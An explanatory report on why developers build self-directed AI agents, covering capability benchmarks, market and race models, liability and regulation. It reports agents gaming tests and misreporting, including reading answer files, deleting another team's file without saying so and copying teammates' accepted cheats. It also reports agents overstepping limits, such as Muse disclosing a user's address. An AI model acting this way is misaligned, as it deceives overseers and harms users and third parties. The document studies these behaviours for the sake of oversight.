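METR's main tasks are self-contained and have answers that a program can check. Its November update also included tasks that need more judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers rated the designs. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, the researchers considered none of the designs useful. But the newest models were "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

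Direct attempts to measure research judgment have given mixed results. In Anthropic's TASTE benchmark, models choose the better of two AI safety research proposals in each of 92 pairs. Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with the benchmark's answers 77 per cent of the time. Claude Fable 5 scored highest of the models tested, at 60 per cent, while random guessing would score about 50. A personal blog post, *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack*, relays more favourable data from real research sessions at Anthropic. Opus 4.7's proposal for the next step beat the human researcher's in half of the cases, and a Claude Mythos model's did so in 60 per cent. These proposals came in the middle of a project that a person had already chosen, and judging the next step may be easier than comparing whole projects.

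These tests all concern how models choose subgoals, including quite broad ones. The models were much better at finding the next experiment than at deciding what was worth studying, so a company might gain by letting them choose experiments while its staff decide what to study. None of the tests gave a model a reason or opportunity to adopt a final goal of its own.

Ordinary work inside companies also seems harder for AI systems than METR's tasks. OpenAI reported in November that its models did worse on tasks from employees than on METR's original ones. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used scores on a general index of capability to estimate the horizons that METR's method would give for the models OpenAI and Google use internally. At an 80 per cent success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as the one in OpenAI's own data and 41 times as long as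 the one in Google's.

The exact ratios depend on Naam's conversion between the two scales, and the companies' tasks differ from METR's in many ways, but a large gap is still plausible. METR notes that its human testers, like its models, start with almost no background, whereas much real work relies on earlier conversations and familiarity with the project. An employee can supply that background by answering a question or correcting a plan. Intervention data from Claude Code are consistent with this. Its users reject whole plans far more often than single commands, and a plan leaves more room to misunderstand what they want.

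### How often do agents cheat?

Success rates can also overstate what a system has done, because an agent that works alone may pass a test without doing the job. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models the same 23 cybersecurity challenges under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 attempts. With no instruction against cheating, the models passed 41.5 per cent of the challenges on average. In 37.1 per cent of those passes, the model had cheated, for example by finding a published solution online or reading the answer from a file that belonged to the testing software. Counting those passes as failures lowers the average to 26.1 per cent. A buyer who relied on the first figure would therefore overestimate the models' rate of success without cheating by a factor of about 1.6.

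The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant failure, reduced the rate of cheating from 33 to 8.5 per cent, but eight models still passed by cheating. Four models cheated more under some of the instructions than they had without them.

The security company Gray Swan measures the same problem in ordinary work. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one of these scenarios, in which an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this.

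| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| xAI Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The intervals around these figures are wide (1.2 to 7.8 per cent for Opus 5.5), and Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, although Faisal reports that it pays for the public ones itself. The differences between the best and worst models are much too large for either fact to explain. All these agents worked alone on the same scenarios, so the differences also show that self-direction does not bring a fixed rate of cheating. Jaffe and Sherburn's auditor found no cheating in the final submissions of the newest models they tested, which they credit partly to careful instructions and task design.

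For a company deciding whether to stop having a person approve a system's steps, the cheating rate matters as much as the success rate. A system that cheats in half its runs needs somebody to inspect its work, which may take longer than approving the steps would have. If it cheats in under 1 per cent of runs, inspecting a sample may be enough, unless a single bad run could do serious damage. Approval would prevent only some of these failures. To prevent the deletion of that 9,100-megabyte file, the approver would have had to know that another team needed it. A tool can also cheat, by giving its user code that passes the tests and does nothing else.

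None of these cheating rates is evidence that the models are self-directed in their goals, because a model could cheat at the same rate whether it pursues the score for its own sake or just has a bad habit.

Companies increasingly run many agents at once, and agents that rarely cheat alone may cheat more often in a team. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of each other's work. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When given new problems and an empty record, 70 per cent of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of agents that had not seen one. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated,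 compared with 2 per cent of the others.

Vaid also changed only the label on the teammate's work, to test whether rejecting the cheat stopped it from spreading. Most agents copied a cheat even when the record marked it as rejected. When an AI reviewer had turned the cheat down, 34 per cent of agents still cheated. An engineer who reviews finished work can keep a bad battery design out of production, but to stop other agents from copying it, the engineer would also have to remove it from the shared record before they read it.

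## When does better performance give developers a reason to build it?

A self-directed system can outperform a tool and still be a bad investment if its accidents cost the developer more than its better performance brings in. It can also make the developer money while leaving everyone else worse off. A simple game with invented numbers shows how both can happen.

### Two developers, one market

Suppose two companies sell AI systems to battery manufacturers, in a market worth 100 points a year. If both sell the same kind of system, each takes half the market. If one sells a self-directed system and the other sells a tool, the first takes 70 and the second takes 30. A company that builds a self-directed system can expect accidents to cost it 10 in refunds and repairs, and to cost outsiders, such as people whose batteries catch fire, another 40.

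Each company's payoff is its market share minus its own accident costs. For company A, the payoffs are:

| Company A's choice | Company B sells a tool | Company B builds a self-directed system |
|---|---|---|
| Sell a tool | 50 | 30 |
| Build a self-directed system | 70 − 10 = 60 | 50 − 10 = 40 |

Each company does better by building, whatever the other does. So both build and earn 40 each, although they would have earned 50 each if neither had built. Outsiders lose 80, which cancels out the companies' combined earnings.

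Against a rival that sells a tool, a developer does better by building a self-directed system if 70 − *c* > 50, where *c* is the developer's own loss from accidents. Against a rival that sells a self-directed system, the condition is 50 − *c* > 30. Both simplify to *c* < 20, so the developer has a reason to build whenever its own loss is less than the 20 points of market share that it gains or avoids losing. Neither condition includes the 40 points that outsiders lose. If the developer had to bear those too, its total loss would be 50 and it would sell a tool.

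Better performance gives a company a reason to build a self-directed system only if it wins customers. In tests of how batteries age, dropping human approval saves about 2 per cent of the time, so a company with the only self-directed system might take just 55 points of the market. Its gain would then be 5 points, less than the accident cost of 10, and neither company would build one.

The game assumes that the market doesn't grow. If self-directed systems attracted new customers and the market grew to 130 when both companies built them, each company would get 65 − 10 = 55. Both would then be better off than with tools, and only outsiders would have a reason to regret the change. The game also allows only two kinds of product, whereas a real system can ask for approval of some steps and not others. The companies choose only once, so neither can hold back this year in the hope that the other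 will do the same next year. Finally, the game assumes that developers know their costs, but a company that expects accidents to cost 10 will build a self-directed system even if they turn out to cost 25.

### A race in which caution costs time

An older paper, *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), models *n* teams competing to be the first to build a very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which is a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise.

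A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to every team. If a rival succeeds, each losing team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 1, a team regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

The model covers any kind of precaution, which could include having a person approve each step. The number *μ* measures how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. It would be high in battery testing and low in programming, where a system that doesn't wait for approval can be many times faster.

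Suppose the teams know nobody's capability, including their own, and all choose the same *s*. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *se* more than letting a rival win. But the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases it has added *ε* to the risk of disaster. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

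*se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or *s* = 1 if *μ*/(*en*) is larger than 1. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. With *μ* = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
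| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity make a disaster more likely here. Surprisingly, so does more information about the teams' capabilities, because a team that knows it is weak takes risks to catch up, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind takes risks to stay ahead. AI companies can compare their models on public benchmarks soon after release, so their situation is probably closer to the last column than the first.

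Racing also leaves the teams themselves worse off. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on this model and gives a formula for a team's average payoff. For two teams with *e* = 1, this payoff is half the expected level of safety. In the no-information case, each team therefore gets 0.25 on average, compared with 0.5 if both had taken every precaution.

The two models differ most in who suffers from an accident. In the race, a disaster ruins the racers too, so they usually keep some precautions. In the market game, most of the harm falls on outsiders, and the companies have no reason to consider it. The race model fits governments or companies that expect the first powerful system to decide the whole competition, while the market game is closer to ordinary products, which can share a market for years. Both models assume that going without approval gives a developer an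 advantage, so neither is evidence that it does.

### Why people might want goal-directed systems

Rohin Shah argued that mathematics doesn't force a capable system to have goals, but he still expects people to build goal-directed ones. In *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, Shah (2019) writes that a superintelligent system would quite likely be goal-directed by default "because of economic efficiency arguments". He has considered several reasons for expecting this and replied to each.

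The simplest reason to build a self-directed system is that people have goals and want help reaching them. Shah replies that a person could set the long-term direction by deciding every morning what the system should do, and the system would plan no further than that evening. He thinks such a system could be extremely useful, though probably still unsafe.

Goal-directed systems can also find methods that no person would have thought of, as AlphaGo did with one move in its 2016 match. Shah considers this a good argument for building them. But he would first look for other ways to exceed human performance, such as a program that reasons as people do but for much longer than a person could.

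He also thought in 2019 that reinforcement learning, which is meant to train systems that maximise a reward, was the technique most likely to take AI past human ability. He doubted that it would work for very long jobs, because training a chief executive in the simplest way would mean letting the program run companies from start to finish, many times over. This objection is somewhat weaker now that self-directed systems can complete software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, but it is still fair for jobs that last for years.

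Two other reasons seem weaker. One is that the only known generally intelligent creatures, people and perhaps some animals, pursue goals. Shah points out that they all came from evolution, a blind search that AI developers don't have to copy. The other is that goals make a system's behavior predictable in one respect. Anyone can predict that Magnus Carlsen will beat an amateur at chess, even if they can't predict his moves. Shah replies that this helps little if the predicted outcome is a catastrophe, and that developers would usually know much more about their own system than its goal.

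Wei Dai, a programmer who has written a great deal about AI safety, added some reasons to build a self-directed system besides getting work done faster. People who fear that others will manipulate them, or that their values will drift, might want a system that preserves their present values. Several groups might agree to build one system that combines their goals, if each could check that it does. And someone might trust a machine with explicit values more than a distant stranger who controls a machine without any.

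These reasons are unusual because they favour goals that users can't easily change. That is close to self-direction in ends, although people would still have set the goals at the start. Shah asked how such goals would avoid human failings, since they have to come from people. Dai answered that people could specify the values directly, or have the system work out what wiser versions of themselves would want. An alliance of governments might need a system with such goals, but a buyer who wants help with batteries does not.

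Dai also argued that goal-directed systems provide economic efficiency "for free". Developers of other kinds of system have to make them both safe and efficient, and competition may push the design back towards a goal-directed one. Shah replied that some chance of causing a catastrophe makes a system less efficient, and hoped to convince developers of the danger. In the market game, this would work if the developers learned that their own cost was above 20, but not if they learned only that outsiders stood to lose more than they had thought. Shah accepted that people might build such systems anyway, because they underestimated the danger or were caught in a race.

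### How useful is planning?

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2022) asks whether people will have strong incentives to build systems that plan and are strategically aware. A system plans, in his sense, if it uses a model of the world to choose actions that promote its objectives. It is strategically aware if that model is good enough to predict the effects of, say, getting more computing power. A system that only answers questions could meet both conditions, so his account covers some systems that are not self-directed.

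He thinks usefulness is the strongest reason to expect such systems. Selling a product, running an experiment and winning an election all involve choosing actions by their likely results, often in situations too new for much trial and error. A system that couldn't do this would be of limited use.

But he is wary of arguing that AI will need an ability because people use it for the same task, and says such arguments have a poor record. For example, the self-driving cars of the time worked with fairly little understanding of their surroundings, although one might have expected them to need a broad understanding. He also says planning systems might stay rare, because many tasks don't seem to need them, specialised systems may do better, and the risks could put developers off.

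The planning also needn't happen in a single system. Carlsmith imagines four programs doing a chief executive's strategic work. One proposes plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, a third predicts whether a panel of judges would find them legal and ethical, and the last divides the chosen plan into tasks. Together the programs work to raise earnings, though none of them has to have that goal itself. This is much like Drexler's set of services, and Carlsmith notes that people could do some of the programs' work as a check on the rest.

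He then gives two reasons why that check may not last. First, people slow fast programs down, as Branwen also argued. Second, if the person's part doesn't really constrain what the system does, it may not matter whether a human or a program performs it. This may already be close to true of Claude Code users, who approve nearly every command.

### Rival armies

Radio jamming gives armies, but not usually companies, a reason to remove human approval. A drone that must wait for a person to approve its next move can't act once an enemy jams its link to that person. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists resistance to jamming as one of three pressures towards autonomous weapons, along with speed and cost. As an example of the cost pressure, the American military's Replicator programme aims to field thousands of autonomous drones for a fraction of the price of traditional aircraft.

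Some of the evidence about speed comes from simulated dogfights in which an AI system consistently beat an experienced F-16 pilot, using manoeuvres too quick and precise for a person. The dogfights didn't test a system whose moves a person had to approve, but nobody could approve moves that fast, so the result still counts against requiring human approval. Grey and Segerie also quote a Ukrainian commander who said his side "already conduct fully robotic operations without human intervention".

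The market game suggests why governments might accept risks that a company wouldn't. Suppose the 100 points stand for security, and a country that alone has autonomous weapons gets 95 of them. Having the weapons is then worth 45 points, so a government would build them even if it expected to lose 40 points to accidents. A company that falls behind can copy its rival's product the following year, but a defeated army may not get that chance. Over time, the armies that remain would tend to be those that stopped requiring human approval, even if most governments had been reluctant to do so.

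These performance gains give developers a reason to let a system choose how to pursue a goal, but not to let it choose the goal. A commander may want a drone that finds its own way to a target without wanting it to decide which war to fight. The pressure is also strongest for fast or remote operations, so a government has much less reason to let a system decide without approval whether to start a war, although a government that feared a very fast attack might be tempted.

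### Do customers want it?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are the best-known skeptics of such forecasts. According to Genewein and colleagues, Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* holds that even very capable AI may have effects no larger than those of the internet or smartphones, and may spread slowly enough for societies to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that poorly controlled AI would make too many errors to be good business.

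If they are right about errors, the developer's own cost is above the threshold of 20 and competition favours the more careful product. Shah made the same argument in reply to Dai. It is convincing when the errors hurt customers, because a manufacturer whose production line stops over a bad setting will look for another supplier. It is less convincing when the errors hurt other people. If a cheap battery burns down a neighbour's flat, its buyer may never learn which AI system designed it.

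Slow adoption would also weaken the incentive. If manufacturers took five years to change suppliers, the first company to sell a self-directed system would gain very little in its first year, and its rival could watch for accidents before deciding whether to follow. The delay would give companies more time to learn their true costs, but it wouldn't change the final shares of the market. A patient developer would still build the system if the gain was large enough.

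Customers pay to have work done, so a system with final goals of its own would attract fewer customers. It would probably also cause more accidents. In the market game, both effects give developers a reason to avoid building such a system.

Some people who build AI have motives other than attracting customers. In the discussion of Shah's essays, one participant suggested that the urge to have children might lead some people to create an AI. Another reported a similar urge and found the idea more appealing than having a child, but wanted to build limited systems without goals. Such motives might matter if one person could build a powerful system cheaply, but they can't explain why large companies spend billions on AI.

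A more serious problem is that customers may get something they never asked for. Carlsmith compares this to selling wooden tables. If people will pay well for tables, and the cheapest way to make them is from flammable wood, manufacturers have an incentive to make flammable tables, even though customers would pay just as much, or more, for ones that don't burn. He thinks the cheapest way to automate many jobs may be to train one planning system with a broad understanding of the world and then adapt it to each job. Planning might also develop in a system whose designers never intended it.

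The same reasoning can apply to a model's goals. Customers don't want a model that tries to please its grader, but OpenAI's training run for o3 made its checkpoints more inclined to do so, at least on some tasks. If that kind of training is also the cheapest way to make a model good at long jobs, developers have an incentive to use it and accept the side effect. The strength of that incentive depends on how much it costs to remove the side effect afterwards.

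### What developers say

AI companies mostly say they build agents because agents are useful. In *Closing the capability gap between frontier AI and everyday use in 2026*, OpenAI executive Fidji Simo set out a plan for a "personal super-assistant", arguing that raw intelligence isn't enough and the company has to make it useful. Her colleague Thibault Sottiaux described the aim as "your own personal agent", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Agent That Executes Complex Workflows*. Neither mentions wanting a system with its own purposes.

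At the World Economic Forum in 2025, Yoshua Bengio said companies were investing heavily in agents because "that's where they can make the fast buck", and he called the pressure to automate work and cut costs "irresistible". *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix* (Goldman, 2026) reports that he has since spoken with leaders at the major AI companies and found that many share his concerns. But companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic believe they have to stay at the frontier to do any good with AI, and he thinks competition pushes them to build ever more powerful systems. Bengio is promoting an alternative to agents, so he isn't neutral. Still, his account is close to the market game, in which each developer may dislike the result but have no reason to stop alone.

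Downloads are good evidence that users want to delegate work to AI. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) tracked about 177,000 tools that developers can connect to AI agents. Some only let an agent look things up, while others let it change something, for example by sending a message. The second group's share of downloads rose from 27 per cent to 65 per cent over 16 months. However, download counts don't show how often people still approve an agent's actions.

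### Muse, Dots and Grok Bot

Within about two months in 2026, three large companies began selling personal agents, which are assistants that carry out everyday tasks for their users. SpaceX introduced Grok Bot in August, Meta launched Muse on 8 September, and OpenAI followed with Dots on 29 September. Muse and Dots can browse the web, send emails and buy things, and each Dot has its own computer in the cloud.

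Muse may have affected when and how OpenAI launched Dots, but it can't be the only reason Dots exist. The timing does look like a race, and Forlini (2026) writes in *Musk says Grok Bot's costs are 'unsustainably high'* that Muse's success convinced the industry that such agents were the next step. But three weeks is very little time to build a product like Dots, so OpenAI had almost certainly started before it could see how Muse would do. It had also been selling a simpler agent, Operator, since early 2025.

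In *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, Osmonbekov (2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up Muse in about six weeks, and that a quarter of them use it every day. They use it mostly for shopping, with an average purchase of more than $200. Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps complete a sale. It expects Muse eventually to earn more per user than its other apps, which bring in several hundred dollars a year from each American. The fee gives Meta a direct reason to have Muse complete purchases rather than only recommend them.

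These figures can't show how much of the demand is for self-direction, because Muse is free for most uses and Meta already reaches an enormous number of people through its other apps. A fair test would compare Muse with a version that was just as capable but asked users to approve every step.

Dots fall between the two products in the market game. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026), they can do background research without being asked, but only with tools that can't send messages or change anything. Purchases need the user's approval, and users have to change their own passwords. One early tester's Dot found an invoice he had forgotten to send, prepared it, and sent it once he agreed. In OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot finds that a television its owner recently bought is now $300 cheaper, and requests a refund after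 the owner approves.

This arrangement makes sense if approval matters most where a mistake would be serious. A person loses little time by approving one purchase, but would lose a lot by approving every web page the agent opened while comparing prices. So far, competition seems to have pushed OpenAI to remove the approvals that took users the most time, but not the ones that protect them from serious mistakes.

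Accidents have already happened. Muse gave a user's home address, without permission, to a stranger on Facebook Marketplace and invited the stranger over. Meta announced that Muse had 10 million users a few weeks after TechSpot reported this, so the incident evidently didn't stop people from signing up, though nobody knows how many it put off. OpenAI delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of similar risks. Its safety chief said the model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and that the company had to weigh this against unauthorised actions. A developer would also delay a persistent model if it expected the model's accidents to cost more than the model would earn. But OpenAI launched Dots on its existing model the day after it delayed Astra, so it kept its place in the market.

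So far, running costs have been a greater obstacle than accidents. *Grok Bot is growing fast* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Grok Bot has 800,000 paying users a week, but Elon Musk calls the cost of running it "unsustainably high relative to revenue". OpenAI at first offered Dots only to subscribers paying $100 a month or more, and the head of its consumer business admitted that Dots use a lot of computing power.

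In the market game, running costs count towards the developer's own cost. If running the agent costs 15 points on top of the 10 for accidents, the total is 25, and building it no longer pays. But running costs can fall quickly. In December, OpenAI opened Dots to subscribers paying $20 a month, after moving some of their work to cheaper models. OpenAI estimates that one of these, GPT-6.2 Sol, costs about a seventh as much as the original model on harder everyday tasks (Forlini, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, 2026). At that ratio, a running cost of 15 would fall to about 2 and the total to about 12, so building would pay again. A developer that expects such a fall may sell an agent at a loss for a while to avoid leaving the market to its rivals. *Zuckerberg Says Billions Will Rely on Personal AI Agents* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes Meta's July plan similarly, as an always-on agent for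 billions of people despite the expense of computing.

Developers may also gain less from building an agent if other companies refuse to deal with it. Amazon has blocked Muse from shopping on its site, arguing that the agent didn't identify itself properly, and is working to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too. An agent that can't buy from the largest online shop loses part of its advantage over a tool that finds a product and leaves the user to order it.

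## What could weaken or remove that incentive?

In the market game, a company can profit from a self-directed system that does more harm than good, because outsiders bear most of the harm. Courts or lawmakers could change this by making the company pay for that harm.

### Making developers pay for accidents

In the game, a developer does better not to build once its own losses exceed 20 points. The developer loses 10 points from accidents, and outsiders lose 40. If courts make the developer pay a fraction *f* of the outsiders' losses, its total loss is 10 + 40*f*, which exceeds 20 when *f* is above a quarter. Liability could therefore remove the incentive even if victims recovered much less than they lost.

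But *f* can easily be too small. Suppose courts award victims 60 per cent of their losses, but only a third of the victims can prove whose system caused the harm. The developer then pays a fifth of the victims' total losses, or 8 points. Its loss of 18 is still low enough to make building worthwhile.

The proof may be hard to get. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which someone lets an AI assistant speed up a home internet connection. The assistant creates seventeen copies of itself and consults other companies' systems, while a group of cheap agents surveys nearby networks. Three months later, the FBI calls because the home has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. By then the cheap agents no longer exist, and no company recognises the agent that approved the change.

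Arbel and colleagues argue that the law first needs "thin identity", a link from every action to the person or company behind it. Banks already have to link payments to identifiable customers. Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the A-corp, which people would own and AI systems would run. Each contract or payment would need the A-corp's digital certificate, so anyone could trace the transaction to the owners.

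This would work well against a fraudulent purchase but less well in the network story, because an agent can log in with a default password without signing anything. To cover such cases, the law would probably have to stop agents from getting computing power or network access without a certificate.

The owners of an A-corp could be held responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented. That standard may be too weak for self-directed systems, because an owner who never saw the system's steps can argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm. Under strict liability, the owner or developer pays for the harm whether or not anyone was careless, so they can't escape liability by leaving the system unsupervised.

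Arbel and colleagues also want the law to act on AI systems directly, by taking away money and computing power that the systems need for their goals. They expect badly managed A-corps to waste their resources and fail, leaving those that pursue a coherent set of goals. Fines might deter such an A-corp. But a market that rewards AI systems for holding on to resources and pursuing coherent goals could also encourage self-direction in ends, which customers have given developers little reason to build. Thin identity is enough to make a developer pay, and it doesn't carry this risk.

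Even a developer that loses every lawsuit can't pay more than it owns. Suppose a self-directed system has a 1 per cent chance each year of an accident that costs outsiders 4,000 points. The average loss is 40 points a year, as in the game. A company that owns only 500 points would go bankrupt after the accident, so it would expect to pay only 5 points a year. Its other accident costs of 10 points would bring its total to 15, and it would build the system.

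Compulsory insurance for the full 4,000 would close this gap, because an insurer would have to charge at least 40 a year to cover its expected payments. Insurers might charge less for a system that asks for approval before irreversible steps, which would give developers a reason to keep the approvals that matter most. But insurers usually set prices from long records of past claims, while AI developers replace their models every few months. A flaw in one popular model could also cause thousands of accidents at once. Published cheating rates would help insurers compare models, but they don't show how much damage the cheating does.

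Liability doesn't favour tools as such, because a developer that makes its self-directed system safe enough can keep selling it. That is a good result if outsiders really are safer.

### Limiting autonomy by rule

A rule could instead forbid some kinds of self-directed system outright. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, divide AI agents into five levels by how much the model controls. In the battery project, the levels might look like this:

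| Level | What the model controls | Battery example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing the program does next | The program displays the model's summary of a test |
| Router | Which path the program takes | The model labels a failure, and the program runs the matching analysis |
| Tool call | Which function to run, and with what inputs | The model picks a simulation and its settings |
| Multi-step agent | What to do next, and whether to continue | The model orders test after test until failures have halved |
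| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | The model writes its own program to control the laboratory |

They argue that risk rises with each level but would rule out only the last, which they define as systems that can write and run their own code "beyond predefined constraints". At the first four levels, developers control the code the system can use, so they can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. Code that the system writes itself may get around such a block in a way no developer foresaw.

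Their evidence is a review of products and earlier research, not a count of accidents. They also cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. People discovered the mistake by comparing separate warning systems. The incident is a strong reason to keep people in charge of rare decisions with catastrophic consequences, but not a strong reason to keep them in charge of routine battery tests.

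The proposed ban would leave much of the incentive in place. Developers could still sell multi-step agents, which are already self-directed in how they carry out a task. The effect on programming agents such as Claude Code is less clear, because they routinely write and run new code. If running that code in a sealed environment counts as a predefined constraint, most of them could stay on the market. If it doesn't, the ban would remove products from the work where self-direction helps most, and developers would strongly oppose it.

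Mitchell and colleagues find no clear benefit in full autonomy, though they accept that more autonomous systems can be more helpful and efficient. They prefer semi-autonomous systems, which keep some human control. In early 2025, they reported that technology companies had held back agents able to make purchases on their own. No rule required this restraint, and less than two years later, Meta and OpenAI both sell agents that buy things, although OpenAI's asks first.

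In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre defines artificial general intelligence as a combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. A driverless car has a lot of autonomy but can only drive, and a chatbot can discuss almost anything but does little by itself. He argues that nobody should build a system with high levels of all three qualities until people can guarantee that it is secure, and that developers should build "Tool AI" instead.

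To enforce this, inspectors must be able to tell when a system has all three properties, but a customer can easily add autonomy later by running a question-answering model in a loop. Aguirre's proposals therefore include tracking and legally capping the computing power that AI uses, as well as strict liability for highly autonomous and general systems. Inspectors can count chips much more easily than they can check whether somebody approved each step.

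A cap on computing power limits capability, not self-direction. It would stop a company from building a very powerful tool but would still allow a weaker system to run unsupervised. Developers also keep finding ways to get more capability from the same computing power, so regulators would have to keep lowering the cap.

Aguirre proposes keeping AI's general capability at about human level. He thinks this would need international cooperation, "but less than one might think", and would still leave a large industry making products for medicine, research and consumers. People who expect the greatest medical advances to come from systems well above human level would consider the resulting delay a serious loss.

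The European Union has already passed a milder rule. Article 14 of its AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. For some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Other high-risk systems don't need a person to approve each step, so a self-directed system that people can reliably stop could comply. The requirement was due to take effect in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it until as late as December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others, partly because technical standards weren't ready.

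### Waymo and the freeways

A narrow rule can work quickly when a regulator can enforce it through a permit. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling the service "an imminent hazard to public safety". Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the cars had repeatedly driven into active roadworks, and that a widely shared video showed one trying to pass police who were holding back traffic. Within days, Waymo also stopped its freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the order didn't apply. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that the restriction will last until Waymo corrects the problems.

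The rule worked because Waymo can't operate in California without the state's permission, and because its cars make mistakes on public roads, where anyone can film them. The department could also take away one freedom and leave the rest, so the cars kept driving on city streets. Most software agents need no permit, and the people they harm may never find out that an agent was involved.

The rule may also make some passengers less safe. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports the company's finding that, over more than 270 million miles, its cars were in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. That figure covers all of Waymo's driving, so it doesn't show that the cars are safer on freeways. If they are, the rule puts passengers who go back to human drivers in more danger.

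### Agreements between rivals

Companies that dislike the competition could agree to sell only tools. In the market game, a company that secretly built a self-directed system would earn 10 points a year more than under the agreement until its rival found out and did the same, and 10 points a year less afterwards.

Suppose each company values next year's income at a fraction *d* of this year's, and cheating takes *k* years to discover. Keeping the agreement then pays if

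*d*ᵏ > 1/2.

If *d* is 0.7, the agreement holds when rivals discover cheating after one year, because 0.7 is more than 0.5, but fails when discovery takes two years, because 0.7² is 0.49. A company that expects the first very powerful system to decide the competition permanently will care even less about later years, and may cheat no matter how quickly its rivals would notice.

Self-direction is hard to detect quickly. The approval setting is part of the scaffold, which a developer can change overnight or vary between customers. Companies also use their best systems internally, where competitors can't see them. An inspector might find that a person approves every command and still not know whether that person reads any of them.

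The most prominent voluntary agreement of 2026, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, doesn't attempt any of this. Leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it with President Trump on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of checks. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and make an independent board committee responsible for fixing problems.

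One clause of the accord comes close to limiting self-direction. It says companies should ensure that their models don't hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. This restricts unintended actions but doesn't require a system to wait for approval. The accord also creates no legal duties. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". On the day of the signing, OpenAI presented a range of products, including Dots, meant to make AI more persistent and independent.

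The accord may still make a later agreement easier to enforce, because outside auditors could discover cheating sooner. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that the six companies had agreed to hire such auditors by the end of December. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* describes an earlier executive order that set up a review of the most advanced models before release, but that review is also voluntary.

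Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes going further by law. His five principles are risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on self-improvement, and control over the pace of the most advanced AI. The speed limit is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build even better ones. It is the principle most likely to limit self-direction, because it could require people to stay involved in AI research. It would not restrict an agent that books laboratory tests or buys televisions.

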